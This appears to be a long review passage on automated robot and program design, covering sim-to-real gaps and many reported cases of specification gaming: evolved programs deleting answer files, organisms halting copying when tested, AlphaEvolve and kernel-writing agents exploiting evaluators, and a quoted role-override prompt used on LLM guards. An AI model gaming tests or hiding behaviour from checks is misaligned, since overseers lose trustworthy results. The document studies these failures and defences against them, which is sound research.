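Wang could describe how the magnetic robots walk, phase by phase. When the field points up, the body arches and stores elastic energy while the back limb stays on the ground. When the field reverses, the body springs the other way and the back limb pushes it forwards. The front limb then lands and the back one lifts. The back limb drives most of the motion because its magnetisation is nearly perpendicular to the field, which produces the most torque.

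Wang attributes the motion to the difference between the two limbs. Yet the robot with more equal limbs travelled farther, 3.67 mm compared with 2.01 mm. Wang suggests that this robot stored more elastic energy because it was shorter for its height. That is plausible, but the robots differ in too many ways to confirm it. A better test would be to make the limbs of one robot equal and simulate it again.

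*Automated design of soft-rigid hybrid robots for dynamic locomotion* (Kobayashi, Takaha and colleagues, 2026) did test one part of its robot, the skeleton, by removing it. Its gradient method designed a silicone body, a skeleton of plastic bars and the timing of the electromagnets that drive the robot. The method measured distance only after the body had settled under gravity, much as Sims had done to stop towers from scoring by falling over. The physical robot walked as the simulation had predicted. Without the skeleton, this way of walking did not appear.

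On its own, that result would have the same weakness as Kriegman's removal claim, because the skeleton also carries force from the magnets into the rubber. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore analysed the shapes in which the body naturally vibrates and the frequency of each. The skeleton appears to give the body natural vibrations close to the frequency of the electromagnets, in shapes that help the robot stride. Others can test this mechanism, for example by running the magnets at a different frequency.

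Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboLDA*, looked for parts that many robots share. They took the best 5% of the designs from three kinds of search in *Evolution Gym* and fitted a statistical model to them. They adapted the model from one that finds topics in documents by grouping words that tend to occur together, so that it groups cells into "organs" by material and position. Leg-like organs appeared in robots that walked, and arm-like ones in robots that carried a box.

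The model fitted the best designs more closely than mediocre ones, which Song and colleagues take as evidence that good robots share a consistent structure. The closer fit may be partly because the winners of a search are often closely related. The model could also design robots for tasks it had not been trained on, which is a stronger result. The best of 25 such robots scored, on average, 106.4% of what the three searches achieved with up to 1,000 tests each. The organs were also useful for control, since robots moved better when the controller shared more information among cells of the same organ.

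These organs describe patterns across many robots, so they cannot show what a particular hole in one robot does. People also have to judge by eye whether each organ resembles a leg or an arm. Song and colleagues acknowledge that some organs have no clear interpretation, and argue that requiring one would make the designs worse.

Kriegman's laboratory has since turned to modular robots that run outdoors. In Northwestern Engineering's *evolved robots are born to run and refuse to die* (2026), he says that the laboratory's earlier robots could not sense their own bodies or coordinate themselves.

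## Modular legged robots designed in simulation and run outdoors

In March 2026, Kriegman's laboratory described four modular legged robots that ran over grass, gravel, mud and tree roots. Its 2023 soft robot had needed a plastic sheet dusted with cornstarch to walk on. Yu and colleagues call the new robots metamachines because each consists of smaller robots bolted together. A program using Bayesian optimisation designed three of the bodies, and people designed the fourth, which the team used for its amputation trials. Press reports nevertheless said that evolution had designed the bodies and that the robots could survive losing limbs.

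### A leg that is also a robot

The building block, or module, has two straight links with a sphere between them. The sphere contains a battery, a circuit board and one motor, which rotates the links relative to each other. A module weighs about 1.4 kg and is 62 cm long when straight. The links meet the motor's axis at 63.5°, so a rotating link sweeps out a cone, and the module bends and straightens as the motor turns. A single module can roll at 0.46 m/s, turn on the spot and jump 37 cm. It can roll over concrete and uneven bricks, but not over grass.

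Each module has 18 docks where another module can attach: four on the sphere, six along each link and one at each tip. Any dock fits any other in three orientations, so two modules can join in 18 × 18 × 3 = 972 ways. In 144 of these, two parallel links would collide, which leaves 828. Most bodies appear twice in that total because swapping two identical modules changes nothing, but the 42 that use the same dock on both modules appear once. There are therefore (828 + 42) ÷ 2 = 435 different two-module bodies.

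Collisions and symmetries are harder to count in larger bodies, so Yu and colleagues estimate the total. A body of N modules has about 16N free docks, and a new module can attach to them in about 16N × 18 × 3 = 864N ways. Dividing by N + 1, because any of the modules could have been the new one, leads to this formula:

number of bodies with N modules ≈ 864^(N−1) ÷ N

For two modules it gives 432, close to the exact count. For five it gives about 1.1 × 10^11.

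### Eight numbers for a body

The most direct way to store a body is as a list of its joints. Each joint needs four whole numbers, which identify the existing module, the dock on that module, the dock on the new module, and the orientation. A five-module body has four joints, so its list has 16 numbers. These lists are awkward to search because the numbers are only labels, so changing a dock number by one can move a limb to a completely different place.

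The team therefore trained an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks, on 500,000 random bodies. One network compresses the list into eight continuous numbers, and the other turns those numbers back into a list. After training, nearby points usually produce similar bodies, so a score at one point helps predict the scores around it. But the training doesn't tie any of the eight numbers to a feature such as the number of legs. The toy walkers' genotypes, with their leg lengths and swing rates, were much easier to interpret.

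The eight numbers specify how the modules connect, but not how the body stands. For each body, the program tries 4,096 random poses, lets each one settle under gravity, and drives the motors with a simple wave for five seconds. It picks a pose with a wide base from which the body travels far without falling over.

Reinforcement learning then trains a controller for that body from scratch, over hundreds of thousands of time steps. As Kriegman told Reuters' *AI-designed 'metamachines' keep moving after damage* (2026), nobody knows whether a design is good until it has had the opportunity to learn. The largest part of the walking reward depends on the forward speed v, in metres per second:

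speed reward = exp(−(v − 0.6)² ÷ 0.15)

The reward is 1 at the target speed of 0.6 m/s, about 0.55 at 0.3 m/s, and 0.09 at either a standstill or 1.2 m/s. A robot flung across the floor by a simulator error would therefore earn almost nothing, whereas Sims's twitching swimmers scored higher the faster they went. Each training episode also ends if the robot falls over, so a tall robot cannot collect much reward by toppling.

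However, the reward gave credit for not turning and penalized jerky movements, so a robot could score fairly well by standing still. The team reduced this incentive by giving little weight to straight walking at first and more once the robot had learned to move.

### Bayesian optimisation or evolution?

Both the July 2025 preprint and the final paper describe the search over bodies as Bayesian optimisation, and the final paper's detailed methods include no breeding or mutation. Northwestern University's *These robots are born to run — and never die* describes it as an evolutionary algorithm that combined and mutated designs, and Reuters repeats this description. The paper's account is correct, but its wording makes the mistake easy to make, because it calls the eight numbers a genotype and refers to the "evolution" of new "species".

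At each step, the program picks the point with the greatest expected improvement under its statistical model. Bodies with more modules can take longer to train, so the program tests several bodies at once without waiting for the slowest. To avoid duplicating work, it gives less priority to points close to bodies still in training.

To explain an evolved body, a researcher can look among its ancestors for the mutation that introduced a limb. A design from Bayesian optimisation has no ancestors, so the nearest substitute is a record of earlier trials and the model's predictions based on them.

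The team ran the search six times on the eight numbers and six times on the original lists. The eight-number searches found significantly better bodies on average. Each of the twelve searches found a body that scored higher in simulation than the team's own four-legged design. Since this was the only hand-made body in the comparison, the result does not show that the search would beat engineers who spent as much effort improving their designs.

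### The price of a controller for every body

*Rapid co-design of Buoyancy-assisted robots for Challenging Locomotion using Gaussian Evolutionary Specialists* (Sinha, Sontakke and colleagues, 2026) reports how long it takes to train a separate controller for each robot body. The robot walks on two thin legs while helium balloons support most of its weight. The search varied up to four numbers: the lengths of the thigh and shin, the lift from the balloons, and the stiffness of the knee springs. Testing 200 bodies with a new controller for each took 85 hours on one graphics processor.

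Sharing controllers was much faster than training one for each body. The team trained six specialist controllers, each for a different region of the design space, and the whole search took 27.7 hours. Its best body could cross a 40 cm obstacle in simulation, compared with 57 cm when every body had its own controller. With one controller for all bodies, the best result was 35.1 cm, and that controller tended to move different bodies in similar ways. On ramps, however, the specialists did as well as individually trained controllers. A shared controller can therefore make a search reject good bodies that need an unusual gait, but how much this matters depends on the task.

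*Evolution and learning in differentiable robots* kept a separate controller for every body and made training faster. Its simulator could train 10,000 robots in parallel, with 35 rounds of gradient-based improvement each. The outer search was a genetic algorithm that ran for 1,000 generations and explored about ten million bodies, compared with at most 600,000 in the largest earlier search the paper lists.

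Even at this scale, the search had trouble with tall robots that fell over, a problem Sims had seen thirty years earlier. It scored robots by how far their centre of mass moved in four seconds, which rewards falling no matter how many bodies are tried.

### Four robots and their gaits

Yu's team built three bodies from the search and one of its own design:

| Robot | Designed by | Gait | Amputation trials |
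|---|---|---|---|
| Three modules | Search, with symmetry rules | Lunges forward like a seal on land | No |
| Four modules | Search | One front limb alternates with a pair of hind limbs | No |
| Five modules | Search | Pushes with limbs made of several modules | No |
| Five-module quadruped | Researchers | Sprawls and bends its spine like a lizard | Yes |

The robots learned to walk on a flat simulated floor, then walked without retraining on every kind of ground the team tried. With separately trained controllers, all four could also jump and turn in the air, and right themselves when someone flipped them over. The paper illustrates a 66° mid-air turn by the quadruped.

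The three-module robot did well on hard ground and mulch. In loose gravel and sand, its "tail" tended to dig into the surface before the robot built up speed. On slippery, uneven ground such as fallen leaves, it sometimes flipped over and had to right itself. The quadruped performed best on sand and hard surfaces.

On a flat surface, the three designs found by the search ranked in speed as the simulator had predicted, with the three-module robot fastest and the five-module robot slowest. This is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate, because three robots would match a predicted order by chance one time in six. Yu and colleagues give no speeds for these robots, so the difference between their real and simulated speeds is unknown. The order would have been the same even if all three had lost two-thirds of their simulated speed, which is about the fraction of its simulated distance that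 Mouret's four-legged robot lost.

The paper explains the gaits largely by comparing them with those of animals. Seals cannot pull their hind flippers forward, so they heave themselves along on land. The comparison with seals helps readers picture how the three-module robot moves, but it does not show that the robot moves this way for the same reason. The robot's rear end might be unable to swing forward usefully, or the controller might have learned to use the rear end as a prop.

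The researchers' choices also partly explain the seal-like layout. In the runs that produced this robot, they favoured symmetrical poses because legged animals lift themselves on pairs of legs. They also rejected any body with more than one unpaired module besides the central one, so a three-module body had to be a trunk with two matching limbs. The search still chose the number of modules and where the limbs attached.

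The team imposed no such rules on the four-module robot, whose gait reminded them of a four-legged animal that has lost a front leg. Such an animal has to compensate because its body and nervous system are suited to four legs, but the robot never had a fourth leg. The gaits may look alike simply because there are few ways to alternate one front limb with two hind limbs.

Neither comparison explains why the three-module robot is faster than the five-module one, or which module does most of the pushing. Locking one motor at a time and retraining the controller would help answer both questions. *Evolution and learning in differentiable robots* reports a simpler test of this kind on a small robot with two motorised springs. When the researchers replaced one motorised spring with a passive one, the robot stopped moving forward. After they added a 9-gram weight to its front, it moved backward.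 Such a test is better evidence of what a part does than a resemblance to an animal, although the team did not search for a new way to drive the altered robot.

### Removing legs from the quadruped

For the damage trials, the team first trained separate controllers for the intact quadruped and for versions missing one limb, both hind limbs, or all but one module. It then trained a single neural network to imitate all of these controllers. The network received no information about which modules were missing, so it had to detect the damage from the difference between the movements it commanded and the sensor readings.

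On the undamaged robot, the new controller was 5.3% faster than the original, a difference that was not statistically significant. After each of three amputations, all at places not cut during training, it moved the robot farther than the original did. The original was a weak baseline because it had never been trained on a damaged body. The trials show that training with damage helps this quadruped, but they do not show how well the three bodies found by the search would cope with damage.

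A separated leg module can roll by itself on suitable ground, but a person has to bolt it back on. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the robots cannot yet attach modules on their own, although Northwestern University writes that a lost leg can roll home and rejoin its team. In the experiments, a remote computer ran the modules' controllers over WiFi. The researchers say the walking controllers are small enough, in principle, to run on a module's own chip.

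### Adding noise to the simulation

Researchers were using noise to narrow the reality gap long before these robots. In 1995, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, evolved neural networks for a simulated two-wheeled robot, then ran them on the real one, which was less than 6 cm across. One task was to avoid obstacles and the other was to approach a lamp. They ran each task with no noise in the simulation, with noise matching the real robot's, and with twice that amount. There were five runs for each combination, and the researchers marked out of ten how closely the real behaviour matched the simulation:

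| Simulated noise | Match when avoiding obstacles | Match when seeking light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured on the robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

They assigned the scores by eye, and five runs is a small sample, but individual cases show why the amount of noise matters. In simulation without noise, one robot learned to circle the room by turning exactly 90° each time. Its network was blind on one side, which did no harm as long as the turns were exact. The real robot's turns varied, so it drifted off course and hit things.

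Small errors are enough to spoil such a plan. If each turn had an independent random error of about 2°, the typical error in the robot's heading after n turns would be 2√n degrees, or 10° after 25 turns. In a noisy simulation, these errors build up during the test, so the plan no longer scores well.

Too much noise in the simulation created a different exploit. One light-seeking robot had a sensor on each side, and both were barely lit when it faced the lamp. In simulation, noise sometimes pushed both readings over the threshold for driving forward. The real sensors were less noisy, so the robot jittered from side to side and made little progress. The researchers rated its match with the simulation two out of ten.

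### Randomised physics and real trials

Yu's team randomised the sensor readings and also varied the robot's mass, friction, link lengths and joint damping from one episode to the next. To imitate WiFi delays, they gave the simulated robot a 50% chance at each step of repeating the previous command instead of carrying out the latest one. A gait that depends on one exact weight or reaction time fails in many of these episodes, so its average reward falls.

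This removes exploits only when the exploits depend on something the program varies. The vibrating soft robots gained energy by sinking into the simulated floor between time steps. Changing their weight or grip might have altered how much energy they gained, but the floor would still have thrown them upwards.

Mouret and colleagues used selection for transferability on their four-legged robot. This method can catch simulator errors that nobody thought to randomise, because it checks the simulator against real trials during the search. If a simulated floor threw robots into the air, the simulation and the trials would disagree sharply, even if the researchers did not know why. The drawback is the work of running trials, which increases when the search covers many bodies, because researchers have to build each one they test. Modules that bolt together make this easier, although Yu's team assembled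 its three searched designs only after the search had chosen them.

All these methods can reduce performance. Suppose one gait covers 5 metres on ground with good grip and 2 metres on slippery ground, while another covers 4 metres on both. A search that weights both surfaces equally selects the second gait, because it averages 4 metres against 3.5. On ground with good grip, the robot then covers a metre less than it would have with the first gait. Selection for transferability can also reduce performance, because it can reject a fast gait that the simulator predicts badly, even if that gait would have worked on the real robot.

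Wide randomisation can also make learning fail. When the simulated conditions varied too much from the start, the modular robots risked learning not to move at all. The team therefore varied mass by only 10% either way during the search over bodies, and kept the friction coefficient between 0.8 and 1.2. It widened the range of masses and lowered friction to between 0.4 and 0.8 only when it retrained the controllers of the chosen designs. The search had therefore picked the bodies using only simulated ground with good grip. If it had included slippery ground, it might have chosen a different body from the three-module robot that flips over on fallen leaves.

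## Programs that pass the test without doing the task

A robot that walks in a simulator may fail on real ground, but an evolved program usually runs on the same kind of computer in the test and in use. The weak point is the test, which tries the program on a limited number of inputs and checks for a few signs of success. Evolution can find programs that produce those signs without doing the task. Researchers were describing such programs by 2001, long before language models could write useful code. Language models now propose many of the mutations, and the programs are longer, but many of the loopholes resemble those found in older systems.

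### Sorting, foraging and playing dead

GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolution. A user supplies the program and a set of tests, and the fitness function counts how many tests each altered version passes. Lehman and colleagues, who gathered accounts from the researchers involved, report that MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg's repair made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order. Checking that the output contained the same numbers as the input would have ruled this out.

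In another GenProg experiment, a program scored well if its output matched the correct answers, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations, many perfect scores appeared at once. The researchers read the winning programs and found they were still broken. One program had deleted the answer files, and the scoring code gave full marks whenever the files were missing, so all the other programs got perfect scores too. In a third project, the researchers limited processor time to stop programs that ran indefinitely. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which used no processor time. The researchers eventually closed these loopholes by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain actions, and GenProg then produced working repairs.

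Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks to study why a network that learns a new task often loses what it learned before. Each network met the same objects several times during its life, and was rewarded for eating food and punished for eating poison. The researchers randomly changed which objects were edible in every generation, so that networks could not inherit the answers. But food and poison came in a fixed order, and networks evolved that alternated between eating and not eating instead of learning which objects were food. The researchers discovered this after noticing how sparse the networks' wiring was. Randomising the order removed the shortcut, because a network that ignores the object in front of it is then right only half the time, if food and poison are equally common.

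Charles Ofria's experiment had no explicit fitness function. Its digital organisms were small programs that copied themselves and competed for room in a computer, so the fastest copiers spread. An organism could speed up its copying by performing certain tasks. Ofria was studying how organisms cope with harmful mutations and wanted to exclude mutations that made them copy faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

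Copying rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces the case to a 2001 paper by Wilke and colleagues and refers to the organisms' "understanding of the test". Selection can explain the result even if the organisms understood nothing. The system deleted every faster mutant that copied itself quickly on the test inputs, so the only faster mutants left were those that happened to stop copying when they received them.

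Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but some organisms evolved to perform the useful tasks only part of the time. A mutant that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow in the test and surviving, after which it could still use the task to copy itself faster. Ofria fixed the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage, instead of relying on a single test, and deleting any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

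### Language models that propose the changes

Most random changes to a program break it. A language model that has read a great deal of code can propose changes that at least make sense, and an automatic evaluator can then select among them. The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, introduced at Google DeepMind. It works in a loop:

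1. A person writes a simple starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a parent from a database of earlier programs, along with a few others for inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
3. A language model suggests edits, usually as passages to find and text to put in their place.
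4. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores it.
5. The program and its scores go into the database, where it can become a parent.

FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system, worked similarly but changed only one function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of suggestions from its language model. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of suggestions.

One of its results was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications, and applying it twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. Nobody had improved on this in 56 years. Checking the new procedure takes only algebra, so the language model's role in finding it doesn't matter.

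In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23 problems and matched it on 36, which leaves eight where it fell short. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, but that the team, who were not experts in many of the fields, needed a day or two.

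### Points in the same place and sofas through walls

Language models often make false statements. Evolution with an evaluator discards their suggestions that score badly, but it cannot discard a bad suggestion that scores highly. Terence Tao, one of the four mathematicians who ran the experiments on the 67 problems, writes in the blog post *math discovery at scale* (2025) that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good" at finding exploits in the team's evaluators.

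In one example, AlphaEvolve worked on a question by the mathematician Paul Erdős, who asked whether every convex polygon has a corner with no four other corners equally far from it. To answer no, AlphaEvolve had to find a polygon in which every corner has four others equally far from it. The first evaluator accepted distances as equal if they agreed to a high numerical precision, and AlphaEvolve met this test by putting many of the corners in almost the same place.

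For example, a polygon might have eight corners in two tight clusters of four. The distances from any corner to the four corners of the other cluster differ by no more than the width of that cluster. If the clusters are 10⁻¹² wide and the evaluator ignores differences below 10⁻¹⁰, the polygon passes.

Georgiev and colleagues describe a score that prevents this. It scales every polygon to the same overall size, then divides the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side, so a shortest side of 0.001 multiplies the error by a million. With this score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every corner had three others equally far from it, which mathematicians already knew to exist, but none with four.

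The moving sofa problem is to find the largest flat shape that can get round a right-angled corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve describes the sofa's path as a list of positions. An evaluator that checked only those positions would not detect a sofa cutting through the wall between two of them, much as the soft-robot simulator did not detect voxels sinking through the floor between time steps. The team therefore counted only the parts of a sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. AlphaEvolve then came within 0.02% of the best possible sofa. For a corridor with turns in three dimensions, it found a sofa with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the better of two earlier candidates.

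The team also invented a logic puzzle, which had a weaker evaluator. Three guards stand before three doors that hide $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one tells the truth only about the prize behind door A. AlphaEvolve had to write a program that asked two yes-or-no questions and opened a door. It soon found a strategy that wins $110 every time if the guards play their roles correctly. But the guards were played by cheap language models, which got confused by the convoluted questions, and the strategy earned only $83 on average. AlphaEvolve rephrased the questions, and earnings rose to $94. A reader's comment under Tao's post quotes the wording that earned the full $110. It told the guard that an override had suspended its role and that it must answer truthfully. This doesn't solve the puzzle, because the puzzle depends on not knowing who is lying.

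Alexander Novikov, who worked on both FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, told Dharna and colleagues that running code written by a language model may be especially prone to specification gaming. FunSearch programs altered the inputs they received or returned types of number that the scoring code did not expect. One program found the correct answer in the computer's memory and replaced it with something easier to match. GenProg had similarly deleted the answer files.

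### Programs too fast to be true

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolution to write kernels, the small programs that do a neural network's arithmetic on a graphics processor. Sakana AI reported that some kernels ran up to 381 times as fast as the standard versions. A kernel had to give the right answer, and after that only speed counted, so a kernel that could avoid the check on its answer would run fastest by doing no work at all.

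Outside readers soon tested the kernels but could not confirm the speed-ups, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). In a statement of 22 February, which *AI CUDA Engineer* reproduces, Sakana AI credited one of these readers with showing that the system had found a way to cheat. A flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory had let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

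*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a loophole in tests of kernels. A kernel that does nothing can pass if the memory where the evaluator reads the result still holds a correct answer from an earlier calculation. Overwriting that memory before every run would close the loophole. The lab also found programs that called a ready-made library instead of containing a new kernel, and programs that contained a new kernel but never used it. These programs give correct answers, so checking only the output cannot catch them.

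Another check is to compare a program's speed with the physical limit of the hardware. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a set of 235 kernel problems from the chip maker NVIDIA, calculates the shortest time in which the hardware could do each job, based on the arithmetic and data movement required. A kernel scores 0.5 if it matches a baseline program and 1 if it reaches the hardware limit. One that appears to beat the limit is almost certainly skipping work, unless the limit itself is wrong. The same reasoning applies to any reported speed-up. A program can become 381 times faster only if the original took at least 381 times the shortest possible time.

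### How often it happens

Lin and colleagues also provide the best-measured rate of 2026. They ran an AI agent that writes and improves kernels on all 235 problems, and flagged 14.5% of its submissions for specification gaming, which they call reward hacking. They describe the system as an agent rather than an evolutionary algorithm, although it also makes repeated attempts to raise a score. The figure includes only the cases their checks and reviewers caught, so the true rate could be higher.

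Rates from different studies are hard to compare. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, cites a test in which the model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and a version trained further with reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. The second figure's closeness to NVIDIA's means little, because the test involved using software tools, not writing kernels. *EvalSafetyGap* advises against pooling such rates and recommends reporting whether a system could inspect its tests, how many independent runs there were, who decided what counted as an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued once the loophole was closed.

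Evolution also makes exploits harder to count, because the programs in a population are related. Suppose each generation keeps the better half of 64 programs and makes one altered copy of each. If one program finds an exploit that gives it an unbeatable score, and its copies inherit the exploit, the number of programs using it doubles every generation and reaches all 64 after six. A rate of 100% would then reflect a single discovery, so counting the independent runs that found an exploit is more informative than counting the programs that used it.

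*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes Vesper, a system that tries to prevent such takeovers. After a program passes the evaluator, a second AI agent reads its code and judges whether the program addresses the problem or exploits the scoring. Programs that fail this check cannot become parents.

A language model that inspects programs can also be misled. Dharna and colleagues describe a system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required, with the aim of filling an archive with every combination of skills. In one experiment, the first model began adding comments that described simple puzzles as requiring advanced skills. The second model copied these descriptions into its labels, so the archive appeared to fill with varied puzzles. The researchers fixed this by removing the comments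 before the second model saw the code.

Recent case reports show how ordinary the flaws can be. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules that decide what a language model should drop from its working memory when space runs short. The evaluator never checked that a program kept only as many items as the memory limit allowed. Ignoring the limit makes the task easier because the model has more information to draw on. The search twice produced programs that exploited the evaluator. The second time, the researchers discarded the final program and reported an earlier one, from step 1,073. They acknowledge that a single run cannot show whether the search can reliably produce such a program or whether this lineage was lucky. The evolving code was also supposed to stay within marked boundaries, but the search software neither enforced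 them nor mentioned them in its standard instructions to the language model.

In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026), the task was to write a scheduling method for cloud computing. While running, some programs looked for the evaluator's scoring functions, used them to test several answers, and returned the best. The researchers found these programs by reading the code. Genuine programs scored about 0.01 at most, while gamed ones typically scored above 0.015, so the researchers excluded everything above 0.015. This cutoff is practical, but it would also exclude a genuine breakthrough and keep any gamed program with a modest score.

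Secret test inputs are a better defence against programs that work only on known cases. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) tested seven leading language models and often found kernels that relied on particular values in the test data instead of solving the general problem. Each model had only one attempt at a kernel. The paper warns that if models can try again after learning which secret tests they failed, they may adjust to those tests without fixing the fault. An evolutionary search that uses secret tests for selection has the same weakness, because every score reveals a little about them. Researchers therefore need some tests that the search never uses.

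### When reading the code helps

Source code lists all of a program's instructions in a language that people can read. Thompson had no such complete description of the tone-sorting circuit, because its logic diagram left out the property that the circuit used to measure time. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for assigning work to Google's data centres that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Google DeepMind (2025) presents the rule's readable code as a practical advantage, because engineers can interpret it, debug it and predict what it will do.

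Reading code is especially useful for catching specification gaming. Anyone who knows what a program is for will be suspicious of a line that deletes the answer file. When a program does perform the task, finding out why it works can be much harder.

People did extract an idea from FunSearch's work on cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points, no three of which lie on a line, in a grid that usually has three positions along each dimension. The aim is to make the collection as large as possible. FunSearch evolved a short function that gave every point a priority, and a fixed program used the priorities to build the set.

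While working on a variant of the problem, the researchers noticed that one high-scoring function treated coordinates four places apart in the same way. With twelve coordinates, for example, the first, fifth and ninth form a group, and rotating the values within the group does not change a point's priority. The researchers confirmed that the whole set had this symmetry, then restricted FunSearch to symmetric sets. With far fewer possibilities to search, it quickly found much larger sets, which led to the biggest improvement in 20 years to the lower bound on the size of the largest cap sets.

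The code was useful because it was short and the pattern was visible in it. The researchers still had to notice the pattern, guess that it mattered and test the guess. Novikov said that nobody had known beforehand whether the best cap sets had short descriptions.

Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve in two modes, which differed greatly in how readable their results were. In "generalizer mode", a program had to build a good object of any size, and it was scored on its average over many sizes. In "search mode", the program was a search method that had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far, and it was scored on the quality of what it found. A chain of specialised programs could produce the final object, each starting where the last had stopped. The team found these programs hard to interpret but could still study the object.

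Generalizer mode produced a new construction of Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. The aim is to make them as small as possible in a grid with p positions along each dimension, where p is a prime number. In three dimensions, for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve's construction has this size:

number of points = p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

For p = 5, the construction uses 53 of the grid's 125 points. Another AI system, Deep Think, worked out the formula and a proof from AlphaEvolve's program, and a third, AlphaProof, put the proof into a form a computer could check. The result improved only slightly on earlier work, but it gave people a general construction and a proof that it works.

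An evolved program can also suggest a good idea without being very good itself. For the related problem of Nikodym sets, AlphaEvolve removed complicated curved surfaces from a three-dimensional grid. Tao writes that this was worse than choosing points at random. But it gave the mathematicians the idea of removing simpler surfaces at random, which beat both methods.

### Solutions that only verify

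Some results come with no explanation of why they work. One problem asks how many points fit on a 64 × 64 grid if no three of them form an isosceles triangle. An earlier team had found a set of 110 and guessed that 112 was possible, but failed to find such a set in months of trying. AlphaEvolve, running in search mode, found one in a few days. A computer can check all 227,920 groups of three points almost instantly, but the check does not show why 112 points fit or whether 113 would. The researchers using AlphaEvolve had told it to expect a nearly fourfold symmetry, with most points near the edges, so it did not discover those features itself.

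For some purposes, it is enough to verify a solution. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* describes using AlphaEvolve to find structures for proofs in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. Researchers in this field must be certain that each structure is correct, and a computer can verify that without anyone understanding how the search found it.

Even short, readable programs may explain little. Tao describes a problem for which AlphaEvolve's code gave the exact function that solved it, where a conventional method would have returned a long list of numbers. But in other cases the code only ran a brute-force search or called an existing optimisation routine, which is easy to follow but gives no insight into the answer.

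A problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad produced both kinds of program. The task is to place rectangular tiles on an n × n grid so that every row and column has exactly one uncovered square, using as few tiles as possible. An easy method uses 2n − 2 tiles, or 70 for a 36 × 36 grid, where the minimum is 45. Georgiev and colleagues scored programs only on grids whose side was a perfect square, such as 36. Some of the evolved programs built the best tiling directly. Others also found it for every perfect square, but the team writes that these programs had reached a working method by chance, without identifying the principle behind it.

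Testing a program on sizes that did not count towards its score can help show whether it embodies a sound principle, though not conclusively. One program was optimal for all perfect squares but did unevenly on other sizes. It could still embody a sound principle for perfect squares, because the best construction for them differs slightly from the one that works for every size.

Researchers can encourage programs that are easier to interpret. Novikov and colleagues had a language model grade qualities such as simplicity and added the grade to a program's scores, although a search could end up exploiting the grader, as the puzzle writer did with its comments. When Georgiev and colleagues wanted programs that people could understand and apply to any size, they showed AlphaEvolve only the best solutions for small sizes. They found that less data seemed to encourage more fundamental ideas.

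## What collections of surprising cases can show

The collection that Lehman and colleagues published in 2018 includes Sims's falling towers, Krčah's upside-down poles, GenProg's deleted answer files and Ofria's organisms that stopped copying themselves during tests. People use persuasive stories like these to argue that automated search is inventive, dangerous or both, but how much the stories prove depends on how the editors gathered them.

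### Ninety stories, thirty-two chosen

The organisers sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists on digital evolution and received 90 submissions. They chose 32, covering work by more than 50 researchers, for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. The contributors of the chosen anecdotes became co-authors, so the accounts are first-hand.

Most such stories had never appeared in print. Lehman and colleagues explain that many scientists consider surprise too subjective to report, and that an odd result often gets in the way of the question the researchers wanted to answer. Papers also tend to present only the final, successful experiments. The stories therefore spread by word of mouth, and some were lost.

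The collection can still be wrong about details, as it was about how Thompson's circuit responded to temperature.

### Four overlapping categories

Lehman and colleagues sort the stories into four rough categories. The first is misspecified fitness functions, where the score rewards something other than what the researchers wanted. The lens system with a lens more than 20 metres thick is an example, because it met every formal requirement but was useless.

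The second category, unintended debugging, covers designs that expose a fault in software or hardware. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They created a force too large for the simulator to store, which it sometimes recorded as zero. These solutions received a perfect score because zero force meant no stress on the aircraft or pilot.

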